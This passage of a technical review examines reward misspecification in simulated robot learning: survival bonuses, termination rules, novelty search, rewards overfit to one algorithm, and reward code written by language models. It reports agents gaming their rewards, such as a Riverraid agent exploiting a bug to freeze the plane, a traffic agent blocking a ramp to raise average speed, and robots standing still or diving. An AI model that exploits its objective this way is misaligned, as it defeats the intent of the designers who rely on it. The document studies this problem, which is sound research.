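The comparison with the velocity reward is stronger than it looks, because the test counted a velocity-trained robot as successful even if it crashed after covering 4 metres. The other two methods use the same distance formula and differ mainly in when they give the reward. The timing therefore seems to matter a great deal, especially for gaps and obstacles, where the robot needs to vary its speed or take a detour.

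The arrival reward also taught the robot to wait until the last moment and then run. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which makes the penalties for moving count less the later they come. For example, suppose the deadline is 250 steps away. A steady walk loses 0.4 points per step, or 100 in total, while a sprint over the last 50 steps loses 3 per step, or 150 in total. With γ at 0.99, the discounted losses are about 37 points for the walk and 16 for the sprint, so training favors the sprint even though it takes more effort.

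To counter this, they subtracted 1 point, before weighting, whenever the robot moved at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. This is the reverse of a survival bonus, because the robot loses reward for idling. A robot could still avoid the penalty by creeping at just over 0.1 metres per second, so it discourages standing still more reliably than it discourages delay.

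The length of the reward window, T_r, also matters. Rudin and colleagues warn that if it is too short, the robot jumps or leans towards the target at the end of the episode, which stops before the robot can crash. Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a Hopper whose input included the time remaining.

The arrival reward makes training less reliable. It comes so late that it is hard for the critic to predict, and changing the random seed can make a run fail. Rudin and colleagues doubled the number of steps per update and cut the episodes from 20 seconds to 6. They also stopped bootstrapping at the time limit, which is correct here because the task ends then and the robot's observations include the remaining time. The arrival reward removed one local optimum, but training still settled in another, in which each robot learned to walk in only one direction, which varied from run to run,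 and turned its body instead of walking sideways or backwards.

### Termination in proportion to the violation

Ordinary termination treats a slight breach of a limit and a complete collapse alike. Chane-Sane and colleagues replace this with a probability of termination that grows with the violation:

δ = maxᵢ [pᵢ × clip(cᵢ⁺ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 0, 1)]

For each constraint i, cᵢ⁺ is how far the robot exceeds the limit, and cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the largest violation in each batch of experience. pᵢ is the highest termination probability the constraint can cause. The learner uses the constraint that gives the largest δ.

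The simulation doesn't actually stop with probability δ. Instead, the method multiplies the current reward and all future rewards by 1 − δ in the learner's calculations. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton metres, a joint applies 4, the recent maximum violation is 2 and p is 0.25. Then

δ = 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125

and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from that step on. If it earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, a single violation costs 12.5 of the 100 points it could otherwise expect. If it makes the same violation on every step, it keeps only about 6.5. Halving the size of the violation would roughly double that, to 13 points, so the learner gains from partial improvement. If every violation ended all future reward, it would get nothing in either case.

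They tested the method, Constraints as Terminations, with more than 60 constraints on a small four-legged robot called Solo-12. Collisions and excessive foot forces had p = 1, while p for the other constraints rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The first comparison took place on flat ground in simulation, with four seeds per method:

| Method | Average total reward | Time with a torque violation |
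|---|---|---|
| Every violation ends future reward | 0 | not applicable |
| p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O, a constrained version of PPO | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

The two strict versions learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives any reward to learn from. Strict termination had worked for Sun and colleagues on simpler walkers, so a rule that works with a few constraints may fail with dozens.

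In tests on the real robot, a version trained with a reward for following the commanded velocity often stood still instead of climbing stairs sideways, and it succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. Chane-Sane and colleagues also trained a version with the commanded velocity as a constraint, which the robot broke if it stood still when told to move. This version succeeded on the sideways stairs in 85% of attempts. Across four obstacles, with 40 attempts at each, success rose from 79.4% to 90.6%, but the share of time with a torque violation also rose, from 0.5% to 1.7%. The researchers suspect that the second version explored unsafe movements more readily.

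Multiplying by 1 − δ works as intended only if the reward is positive. A violation that gives δ = 0.2 improves a reward of −0.5 to −0.4. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that a violation also shrinks any effort penalty included in the reward. It therefore makes every term non-negative and rewards gentle movement instead of penalising rough movement. A non-negative total would be enough to ensure that violations never increase the return. Making each term non-negative guarantees such a total without clipping, but it also introduces a hidden survival bonus.

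### Learning the cost of a reset

Average-reward methods such as ATRPO can't let a fall end the run, because zero reward forever afterwards would bring the average down to zero however well the robot had walked. ATRPO therefore resets the robot after a fall and subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward. The designer has to choose the size of that penalty.

Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, extend SAC to average reward and let the program adjust the cost. The designer sets a limit ε on how often the robot may fall, and the method looks for a policy that maximises

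ρ − λ(ρ_reset − ε)

Here ρ is the average reward without the reset cost, ρ_reset is the fraction of steps that end in a fall, and λ is the reset cost. A separate critic estimates ρ_reset. The program raises λ while the robot falls more often than the limit allows and lowers it when the robot falls less often. The limit doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, so it is easier to interpret than a penalty in points. A limit of 0.001, for instance, allows one fall per 1,000 steps.

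This feedback might also help a robot that has settled into standing still. As with ATRPO, a gait with forward reward f that falls every T steps is better than standing if f exceeds the reset cost λ divided by T. With f = 2 and T = 200, walking is better as long as λ is below 400. If λ rises above that, the robot may stop walking. But a standing robot never falls, so λ then drops until walking is better again. Whether the robot would start walking again depends on how much it still explores, and Hisaki and Ono don't test this case.

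The size of the cost affected performance on Ant, where the experiments compared the automatic adjustment with fixed costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500. A cost of 10 was the best fixed setting, and the others reduced performance. ATRPO's experiments had used 100.

Over ten runs per task, RVI-SAC matched or beat SAC with its best discount factor on all of the six MuJoCo tasks except HalfCheetah. SAC needed γ = 0.999 on Swimmer and did better with 0.99 elsewhere, while RVI-SAC has no discount factor to tune. The reset cost alone doesn't explain the result, because RVI-SAC still performed better on Ant when Hisaki and Ono gave ordinary SAC the same automatic cost.

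### Ending episodes that go nowhere

If standing still scores well because the episode lasts 1,000 steps, one repair is to end it when the robot stops moving. With a limit of 100 motionless steps, a standing Humanoid earns 500 points instead of 5,000. The gait that earns 1,400 points before the robot falls would then score much higher than standing still, even with the survival bonus in place.

Researchers already stop stalled robots early, but usually to save time. Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023), in *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, point out that such rules need knowledge of the task and can miss useless behaviour. A wheeled robot that spins on the spot, for example, still counts as moving. Stopping stalled walkers would also prevent them from learning to stand when told to. If the reward per step is negative, it would encourage them to stall, because ending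 the episode would end the penalties.

A method with a critic also has to record the stall as a termination. If the code treats the stall as a time limit and keeps bootstrapping, the critic's estimate for standing stays at 500 discounted points, so the rule saves computing time but doesn't make standing less attractive.

Arza and colleagues propose a more general rule called GESP, which compares the reward that a new policy has accumulated with the record of the best policy so far. Let F(t) be the new policy's total after t steps, B(t) the best policy's total and g a grace period. The evaluation stops after the grace period if

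max{F(t), F(t − g)} < min{B(t), B(t − g)}

A new policy may lag behind the best one by up to g steps. In five test environments, the method cut computing time by up to 75% and performed about as well as stopping rules designed for each task.

A survival bonus makes this rule slower to reject standing. If the grace period is 50 steps and the best Humanoid walks at 1 metre per second, the rule without the bonus rejects a motionless Humanoid almost as soon as the grace period ends. With a bonus of 5, the walker receives 6.25 points per step and the standing robot receives 5. The rule then rejects the standing robot only after step 250, when the walker's lead exceeds 50 steps of its own reward.

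At that point, GESP returns the partial total of about 1,255 points, which is less than the 1,400 of the unstable gait. The rule can therefore make standing less attractive once the search has found a robot that walks. It can't help the search find that first walker, because until then the best policy found is one that stands. It also relies on early totals usually predicting final ones, so it may reject a policy that starts slowly and does well later.

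### Rewarding new behaviour

Novelty search favours policies that behave differently from earlier ones. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added it to OpenAI's evolution strategy in three versions. For Humanoid, they describe each policy's behaviour by the robot's final position on the floor. A policy's novelty is the average distance from that position to the ten nearest in an archive of earlier final positions.

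The first version, NS-ES, updates the policy's parameters using only novelty, not return. NSR-ES ranks the policies by return and by novelty, then averages the two ranks. NSRA-ES adjusts the balance between return and novelty during the search. It starts with a weight w of 1 on return and 0 on novelty, lowers w by 0.05 after 50 generations without a new best return, and raises it when the return improves. All three maintain five separate policies, so one can explore elsewhere while another is stuck.

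The earlier example of one update from a standing Humanoid shows why this could help. The update used four policies. One stepped forward, fell and ended up about 4.8 metres from the start, one shuffled and ended up about 0.75 metres away, and their two mirror images stood and hardly moved. If the archive contains only standing policies, the ranks are as follows.

| Policy | Rank by return, with the bonus | Rank by novelty | Average |
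|---|---|---|---|
| Steps forward and falls | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shuffles | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Stands (both policies) | 0 | −0.33 | −0.17 |

With return alone, the change that produced the steps has a weight of −0.5, so the search moves away from stepping. With the averaged ranks, its weight is 0 − (−0.17) = +0.17, so the search moves towards stepping despite the survival bonus. But a dive also scores higher than standing on this measure of novelty, because a robot that falls two metres away has reached a new place.

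NSRA-ES would respond more slowly, because in this example the weight on stepping becomes positive only once w drops below 0.625, which takes at least 400 generations. It could take far longer if the standing robot keeps slightly reducing its effort, because each new best return resets the count of generations without improvement and prevents w from falling.

Conti and colleagues tested the methods on a Humanoid with a reward for standing and for distance from the start in any direction. They then built a harder version with a three-sided enclosure in front of the robot. There, the only reward was distance in the forward direction, so a robot that followed the reward walked straight into the enclosure. The supplement to *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the median scores over ten runs:

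| Method | Humanoid without the trap | Humanoid with the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evolution strategy | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| NS-ES | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| NSR-ES | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| NSRA-ES | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

The ordinary strategy got stuck in the enclosure in every run. The versions that searched for novelty found ways around it, and NSRA-ES did best even though it walked into the trap at first. Without the trap, NS-ES and NSR-ES scored significantly lower than the ordinary strategy, while NSRA-ES did about as well.

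This is good evidence that novelty can free an evolution strategy from a local optimum, but that optimum was created by a wall, and the reward had no survival bonus. In the version that did reward standing, the ordinary strategy already scored well, so it wasn't stuck standing still. The Atari game Seaquest comes closer to the walking problem. The ordinary strategy kept its submarine under water shooting fish until it ran out of air, because surfacing means giving up points for a while. NSR-ES learned to surface and raised the median score from 960 to 2,330. A standing robot faces a similar trade-off when its first steps reduce its survival bonus.

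Quality diversity methods, which include NSR-ES, NSRA-ES and the MAP-Elites grid that Nilsson and Cully used, look for policies that are both different and good. In all of them, the designer has to choose which differences count. End position, for example, distinguishes a steady walk from standing but not from a lunge that covers the same distance.

### A humanoid that stops at stepping stones

Standing still remains a problem in current robotics, even without an explicit survival bonus. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 90-centimetre humanoid to cross difficult terrain using a depth camera and a velocity command. When they trained a policy from scratch, the robot tended to stop before the hardest obstacles, including stepping stones and balance beams, because crossing them risked a fall. They report that the robot never crossed with only the usual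 exponential reward for matching the commanded velocity.

The published weights help to explain why. The reward gives up to 2 points per step for matching the forward velocity, 2 for matching the turning rate and 1.1 for staying upright. When the command is to walk straight ahead, a robot that has stopped still collects the last two in full, so they act as a survival bonus of 3.1 points per step. A perfect walker earns 5.1. If we ignore penalties and discounting, a robot that tries to cross must therefore stay up for 61% of the remaining time to earn as much as one that waits.

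Chen and colleagues couldn't reward arrival at a place, because their robot has no reliable measure of its position. They added a velocity-slack bonus of 1.5 points for each step in which the robot's forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. With the bonus, a crossing must last 47% of the remaining time, down from 61%. The robot can also slow down at an obstacle without losing all of its reward for moving. With σ² at 0.25 (an assumed value) and a command of 1 metre per second, the exponential term gives only about 0.28 points at 0.3 metres per second, and the slack bonus raises the total to about 1.78.

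However, the bonus is all-or-nothing. It is zero at 0.2 metres per second and reaches its full value at 0.3, so the robot has to reach the rewarded speed range before it can learn from the bonus. Training on easier terrain first probably helps, because the robot can already walk when it reaches the first difficult obstacle.

Chen and colleagues also relaxed one of their termination rules. When the robot tilts by more than 63 degrees, the episode ends with a probability of only 0.01 per step, so the robot has an average of 100 steps, or two seconds, to recover. Contact between the torso and the ground normally ends the episode at once, but at any given time a random 10% of the simulated robots are exempt from that rule.

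The finished policy crossed stepping stones and a balance beam in 99.9% of simulated trials, and crossed stepping stones and a narrow plank on the real robot. The ablation study removes other parts of the system, such as the policy's memory and the final round of training, so the results don't show how much of the success is due to the slack bonus. Training the same policy with and without the bonus, under both the soft and the strict tilt rule, would show whether it learned to cross because of the bonus or because the soft rule lowered the penalty for failing.

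## What these cases show about reward misspecification

A Humanoid that stands still, a Walker2D that dives and an imitation learner that doubles back all fail to do what their designers wanted, but for different reasons, so a change that helps one can make another worse. For example, better search can get a standing Humanoid to walk, but it would only help a robot that loses points on every time step learn to fall sooner.

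### Sorting the faults

The cases so far involve three faults:

- **Wrong target:** the policy that maximises the written reward isn't the behaviour the designer wants.
- **Unreachable target:** the best policy is the wanted one, but the learner settles on something else.
- **Fitted reward:** designers adjusted the reward until one algorithm succeeded, and it misleads other algorithms.

We can check whether the reward or the search is at fault by scoring an example of the wanted behaviour under the written reward. If the example scores higher than the learned policy, the search failed. If it scores lower, the reward probably favours the wrong behaviour. We can check whether a reward was fitted to a particular algorithm by training a different algorithm on the same reward.

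| Case | Fault | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that loses 0.5 points per step falls at once | wrong target | falling on step 20 costs 10 points, staying up costs 500 |
| An imitation learner repeats a move instead of finishing | wrong target | the detour is worth 1.06, the expert's route 0.77 |
| A Swimmer trained with γ = 0.99 makes one quick burst | wrong target | the burst has the higher discounted return |
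| MuJoCo's Humanoid stands still | unreachable target | standing earns 5,000, the best known linear policy 11,600 |
| A character mimes a backflip on the ground | unreachable target | it scores 0.379, a character trained with early termination 0.791 |
| PyBullet's Hopper stands still with an evolution strategy but walks with PPO | fitted reward | the reward is the same for both |

One case can involve several faults. PyBullet's reward also has a target that is unreachable for the evolution strategy. On Walker2D, walking can earn more than standing. The TD3 walkers that Reda and colleagues trained averaged about 2,460 points, while a robot that stands can collect only about 1,000. A sound target can look wrong when the wanted behaviour is judged from a mediocre example, as it did at first on Hopper and Walker2D, where motionless robots outscored those that PPO had taught to walk.

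### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), give a definition of fitting that we can apply to walkers. Let M(r, D) be the average true performance of the policies that a set of learners D produces under the reward r. A reward r₁ is overfit to a small set D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse there but better over a wider set D:

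M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

In the reward swap between PPO and an evolution strategy, Hopper walked further under the standard reward than under progress alone when trained with PPO, and the reverse was true with the evolution strategy. The standard reward is overfit to PPO if progress alone gives the greater average distance over both algorithms, and progress alone is overfit to the evolution strategy if the standard reward gives the greater average. One of the two rewards must therefore be overfit unless the averages tie, but which one depends on the algorithms we include in the average.

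Booth and colleagues tested how common this is in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They trained a simple algorithm, Q-learning, on 5,196 of these rewards, then changed its discount factor or learning rate and ranked the rewards again by true score. The rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards, the highest correlation was 0.25, between PPO and a related method, A2C. The scores cover the whole of training, so some of the disagreement may reflect how fast the algorithms learned.

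In a second study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues checked for overfitting among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is lenient because the required margin was only 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes, or 4 steps per episode, and any discarded reward could meet it with any of the algorithms. Overfitting evidently happens easily, but the 68% probably overstates how often it does serious harm.

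More than half of the experts (53%) submitted a reward with a wrong target in at least some layouts. The usual cause resembles the thinking behind a survival bonus. Most experts (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, and few considered how the rewards would add up. One expert gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 point for being neither, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Rewards for being upright add up in the same way, but a Humanoid that only stands has not found the best policy under its reward, as the drinking agent has.

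Nothing falls over in the gridworld and every episode has the same length, so the study doesn't test survival bonuses or termination. Its results on the discount factor, γ, are the most relevant because γ also sets how heavily a survival bonus penalises a fall. Readers often can't check for this effect. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that only 1 of 10 papers on self-driving cars thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length.

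Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Mania and colleagues had in effect already done this by leaving the survival bonus out of the reward when they trained walkers and including it when they tested them.

### What a high score can hide

A reward can also mislead when researchers use it only for testing. They often compare methods by how many episodes each needs to reach a threshold score. On Humanoid, the thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 points discussed earlier require little or no walking, so a method that quickly learns to stand can appear to have quickly learned to walk.

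The stricter threshold of 6,000 doesn't guarantee a stable walk either. A Humanoid that runs at 4 metres per second and falls after 600 steps collects 600 × (5 + 5) = 6,000 points. The thresholds that Mania and colleagues used for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant were between three and four and a half times the return for standing, which made them more informative. Reporting the distance travelled and the episode length next to the return would remove most of the ambiguity.

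A high score can also wrongly suggest that a method has inferred a task's goal. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) tested whether a program could infer a reward from imperfect demonstrations. They switched off early termination in Hopper and Ant because, with it on, an episode's return is almost proportional to its length. For example, a Hopper that moves at 2 metres per second earns 3 points per step until it falls. A learned reward that gave the same positive value at every step would therefore correlate almost perfectly with the true return, even though it contains no information about hopping.

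They also argue that a Hopper rewarded with only 1 point per step would learn to hop forward to stay alive, because it can't stand still or hop backwards. They present this as an intuition, and other experiments contradict its premise. Evolutionary search on Hopper settled on balancing without moving, and PPO without discounting learned to stay in place. The constant-reward experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, but its score of around 1,000 points doesn't show whether the Hopper hopped or stood still. A better test would train several algorithms on the constant reward alone and report how far the Hopper travels. Learners with noisy actions seem the most likely to hop, because they can't easily hold a pose.

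The concern about inferred rewards applies whether or not the Hopper hops. With termination off, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a constant reward gives every episode the same total and can't be mistaken for a good reward. Under these conditions, the reward that an earlier method, D-REX, learned for Hopper from its usual training data had a correlation of −0.02 with the true reward, a result that termination could have hidden. With data from the new method, the correlation rose to 0.88.

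The choice of benchmark can change which algorithm looks best. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared algorithms on Gym's Hopper and the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper, using 30 seeds. The Control Suite version has a different reward, no early termination and an extra joint. On Gym's version, two methods that learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC. On the Control Suite's version, SAC struggled, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward.

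Voelcker and colleagues also ran Gym's Hopper without termination to see whether termination explained the difference. SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, and MBPO did worse. Termination therefore can't explain why ALM failed on the Control Suite's Hopper, though the experiment doesn't show whether the reward or the extra joint was responsible.

Termination may matter more for DIAYN, a method that uses no task reward and learns a set of behaviours that a second network can tell apart. Its original developers obtained varied movements on Gym's Hopper, but Voelcker and colleagues obtained static poses on the Control Suite's Hopper, where such poses are easy to tell apart and no longer end the episode. Voelcker and colleagues attribute the poses to the missing termination rule, but the robot's body also differs between the two versions.

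### When a better learner behaves worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable learners can do worse by the designer's standards, although on Humanoid a more capable learner should do better than stand still. They wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the learner's power, mainly by changing the size of its neural networks. With five of the nine rewards, greater power led to lower true reward, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly.

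One traffic task rewarded high average speed, although the true aim was a short average commute. With smaller networks, an automated car merged onto a highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. With larger networks, the car stopped on the ramp. The other cars no longer had to make room, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

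Both findings can hold because a stronger learner finds policies that earn more of the written reward. This helps when the reward favors the intended behavior but weaker learners fail to find it, as with the Humanoid that stands still when walking or running would earn more. It does harm when the reward favors the wrong behavior, as with the merging car, which earns more by blocking the ramp.

A close parallel to standing still occurred in Riverraid, where one faulty reward function favored keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks usually flew better, which also raised the true score because the plane passed more checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game went on, which earned a high reward for survival. A stronger learner has little to gain by moving the halted plane, which is already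 safe without shooting, whereas it could earn much more by making a standing Humanoid run.

The same learner can also improve at first and then get worse. In another Riverraid experiment, the written reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. The written and true rewards rose together early in training, but later the true reward fell. Walkers could do the same. While Pagliuca and colleagues were developing their progress-based reward for PyBullet's Humanoid, the simulated humanoid learned to launch itself by forcing its joints past their limits.

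"More capable" also means different things in the two cases. Pan and colleagues varied network size, training time and the precision of actions and observations. The Humanoid doesn't seem to need a larger network to go from standing to running, since a linear policy with 6,392 weights can make it run. With the bonus in place, OpenAI's evolution strategy trained networks with 166,673 weights that averaged only slightly more than the return for standing. To get past standing, the learner needs a better way to explore or assign credit.

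Four of the nine faulty rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Humanoid's default reward arguably has the same flaw. In the experiments on network size, only one of those four lowered the true reward. This fits the evidence from walking, where a badly weighted bonus can mislead a learner without changing the best policy, though four examples are too few to establish a rule.

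### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write reward functions for many simulated robots. Typically, the model proposes reward code, a learner trains on it, and the model revises the code after receiving the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. *REvolve* was the strongest overall, though another method beat it on HumanoidBench. One of *REvolve*'s humanoid rewards gave 15 points per step for survival.

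Robots could score high on HumanoidBench while moving unnaturally. Of 67 trained policies, 9 exceeded 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers who rated the videos judged all 9 unnatural. To test whether the learning algorithms alone were responsible, the researchers scripted one policy that hopped facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards on the walking and crawling tasks. This is good evidence of a fault in the benchmark's reward, which the language models didn't write.

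*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) describes failed rewards that the language model Claude wrote for Ant and Humanoid. The positive part of the Ant reward is

2.0 × speed × heading × upright + 0.8 × upright + 0.5 × heading + 0.4 × height

The reward then subtracts several penalties, including 5 points for early termination. If the posture scores run from 0 to 1, an Ant that stands still in a good posture collects 1.7 points per step, which is in effect a survival bonus. The termination penalty adds little to the incentive to survive, since at γ = 0.99 it equals only 0.05 points per step. The Humanoid reward has the same structure, with up to 2.3 points per step for posture and a termination penalty of 8.

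These hidden bonuses don't fully explain the failures. At 1 metre per second, a gait would have to last 46% of the episode to match standing still under either reward, ignoring penalties. The default rewards require 50% for Ant and 80% for Humanoid. *LLMs as MDP Designers* suggests that the problem may lie in multiplying speed by posture. Suppose an Ant's first clumsy step moves it at 0.2 metres per second and lowers its heading and upright scores from 1 to 0.8. The speed term then pays

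2.0 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256

but the posture terms drop by 0.26. The step gains nothing, even before the penalties for sideways and vertical movement. If speed were a separate term, it would pay 0.4 and the step would come out ahead. The paper's successful Humanoid reward does keep speed separate, but a fair test would change only that term.

A language model can also create the opposite problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each extra shaping term gives a policy something new to exploit. The best Hopper reward in *RoboMoRe* (2025), which designs robot bodies and rewards together, keeps the health bonus but replaces speed v with eᵛ − 1. With the default weights and ignoring the effort penalty, standing still for a full episode earns 1,000 points. A dive at 4 metres per second for 30 steps earns about 1,640, compared with 150 under the default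 reward. Steady hopping at 2 metres per second earns about 7,400, so the reward still favours hopping, but it creates a stronger incentive to dive before the policy learns to hop.

The same code contains a simpler mistake. According to its comment, one term penalises large differences between consecutive actions. The formula instead compares the torques of neighbouring joints within a single action, so it penalises the Hopper for applying different torques to them.

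Checking a reward without training a robot may not catch a survival bonus. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) scores reward code by comparing the total reward it gives an expert's episode with the totals it gives other recorded episodes and noisy copies of the expert's own. The code scores well if few of these totals exceed the expert's by more than a small tolerance. A constant reward of 1 per step would get a perfect score if the expert lasts the full episode and the tolerance is above zero. No recorded episode can be longer than the expert's, and the noisy copies are the same length, so no total would exceed the expert's by more than the tolerance.

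Choosing the size of a bonus may be especially difficult for a language model. *MAPL* (2026) reports that these models have a limited grasp of numerical reward values, and that their rewards still need repeated revision and substantial manual tuning. The right bonus also depends on the discount factor, the time limit and the learning algorithm, which usually aren't in the reward code. Some prompts supply part of this information. For instance, the Humanoid description in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has an entry for termination.

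A reward that works in simulation can still fail on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a real Go1, a four-legged robot, stayed at 0.0 metres per second with a reward that the method Eureka had found in simulation alone. It walked at 1.21 metres per second with a reward from a related method, DrEureka. The survey doesn't link the failure to a survival bonus.

### Is standing still a fault of the reward?

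One could object that standing still is an optimisation failure, not a result of misspecification. In Humanoid, running yields far more reward than standing, and some searches progressed beyond standing with the bonus apparently in place. On this view, the problem lies in the learner, just as a program that plays chess badly doesn't prove that the rules are wrong.

The objection is right about the best policy, but learning also depends on how the reward ranks worse policies. A reward given only for reaching a distant goal can also leave a learner stuck, but it scores every failed attempt as zero. The survival bonus ranks standing above a first unstable walk, which steers an evolution strategy away from walking. The shaping theorem doesn't address this problem, because it guarantees only that the best policy stays the same.

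Whether the ranking is wrong depends on its purpose. Someone choosing between these two policies for an expensive robot might well pick the one that stands. *LPPG-RL* (2025) makes survival the first objective on Humanoid, ahead of forward movement and energy use. Applied strictly, that order would rank a robot that stands for 1,000 steps above one that walks for 999 and falls. The order may be sensible for judging finished policies, but it is a poor guide for a learner that can't walk yet.

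In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in the context the designer wrote it for. If the designers of Humanoid added the survival bonus to help noisy policies, as Mania and colleagues suspect, they were planning for a learner that couldn't simply hold a pose. An evolution strategy with deterministic policies can, so the same reward has a different effect. In that sense, the reward is misspecified for the evolution strategy, even though the highest-scoring policy runs.
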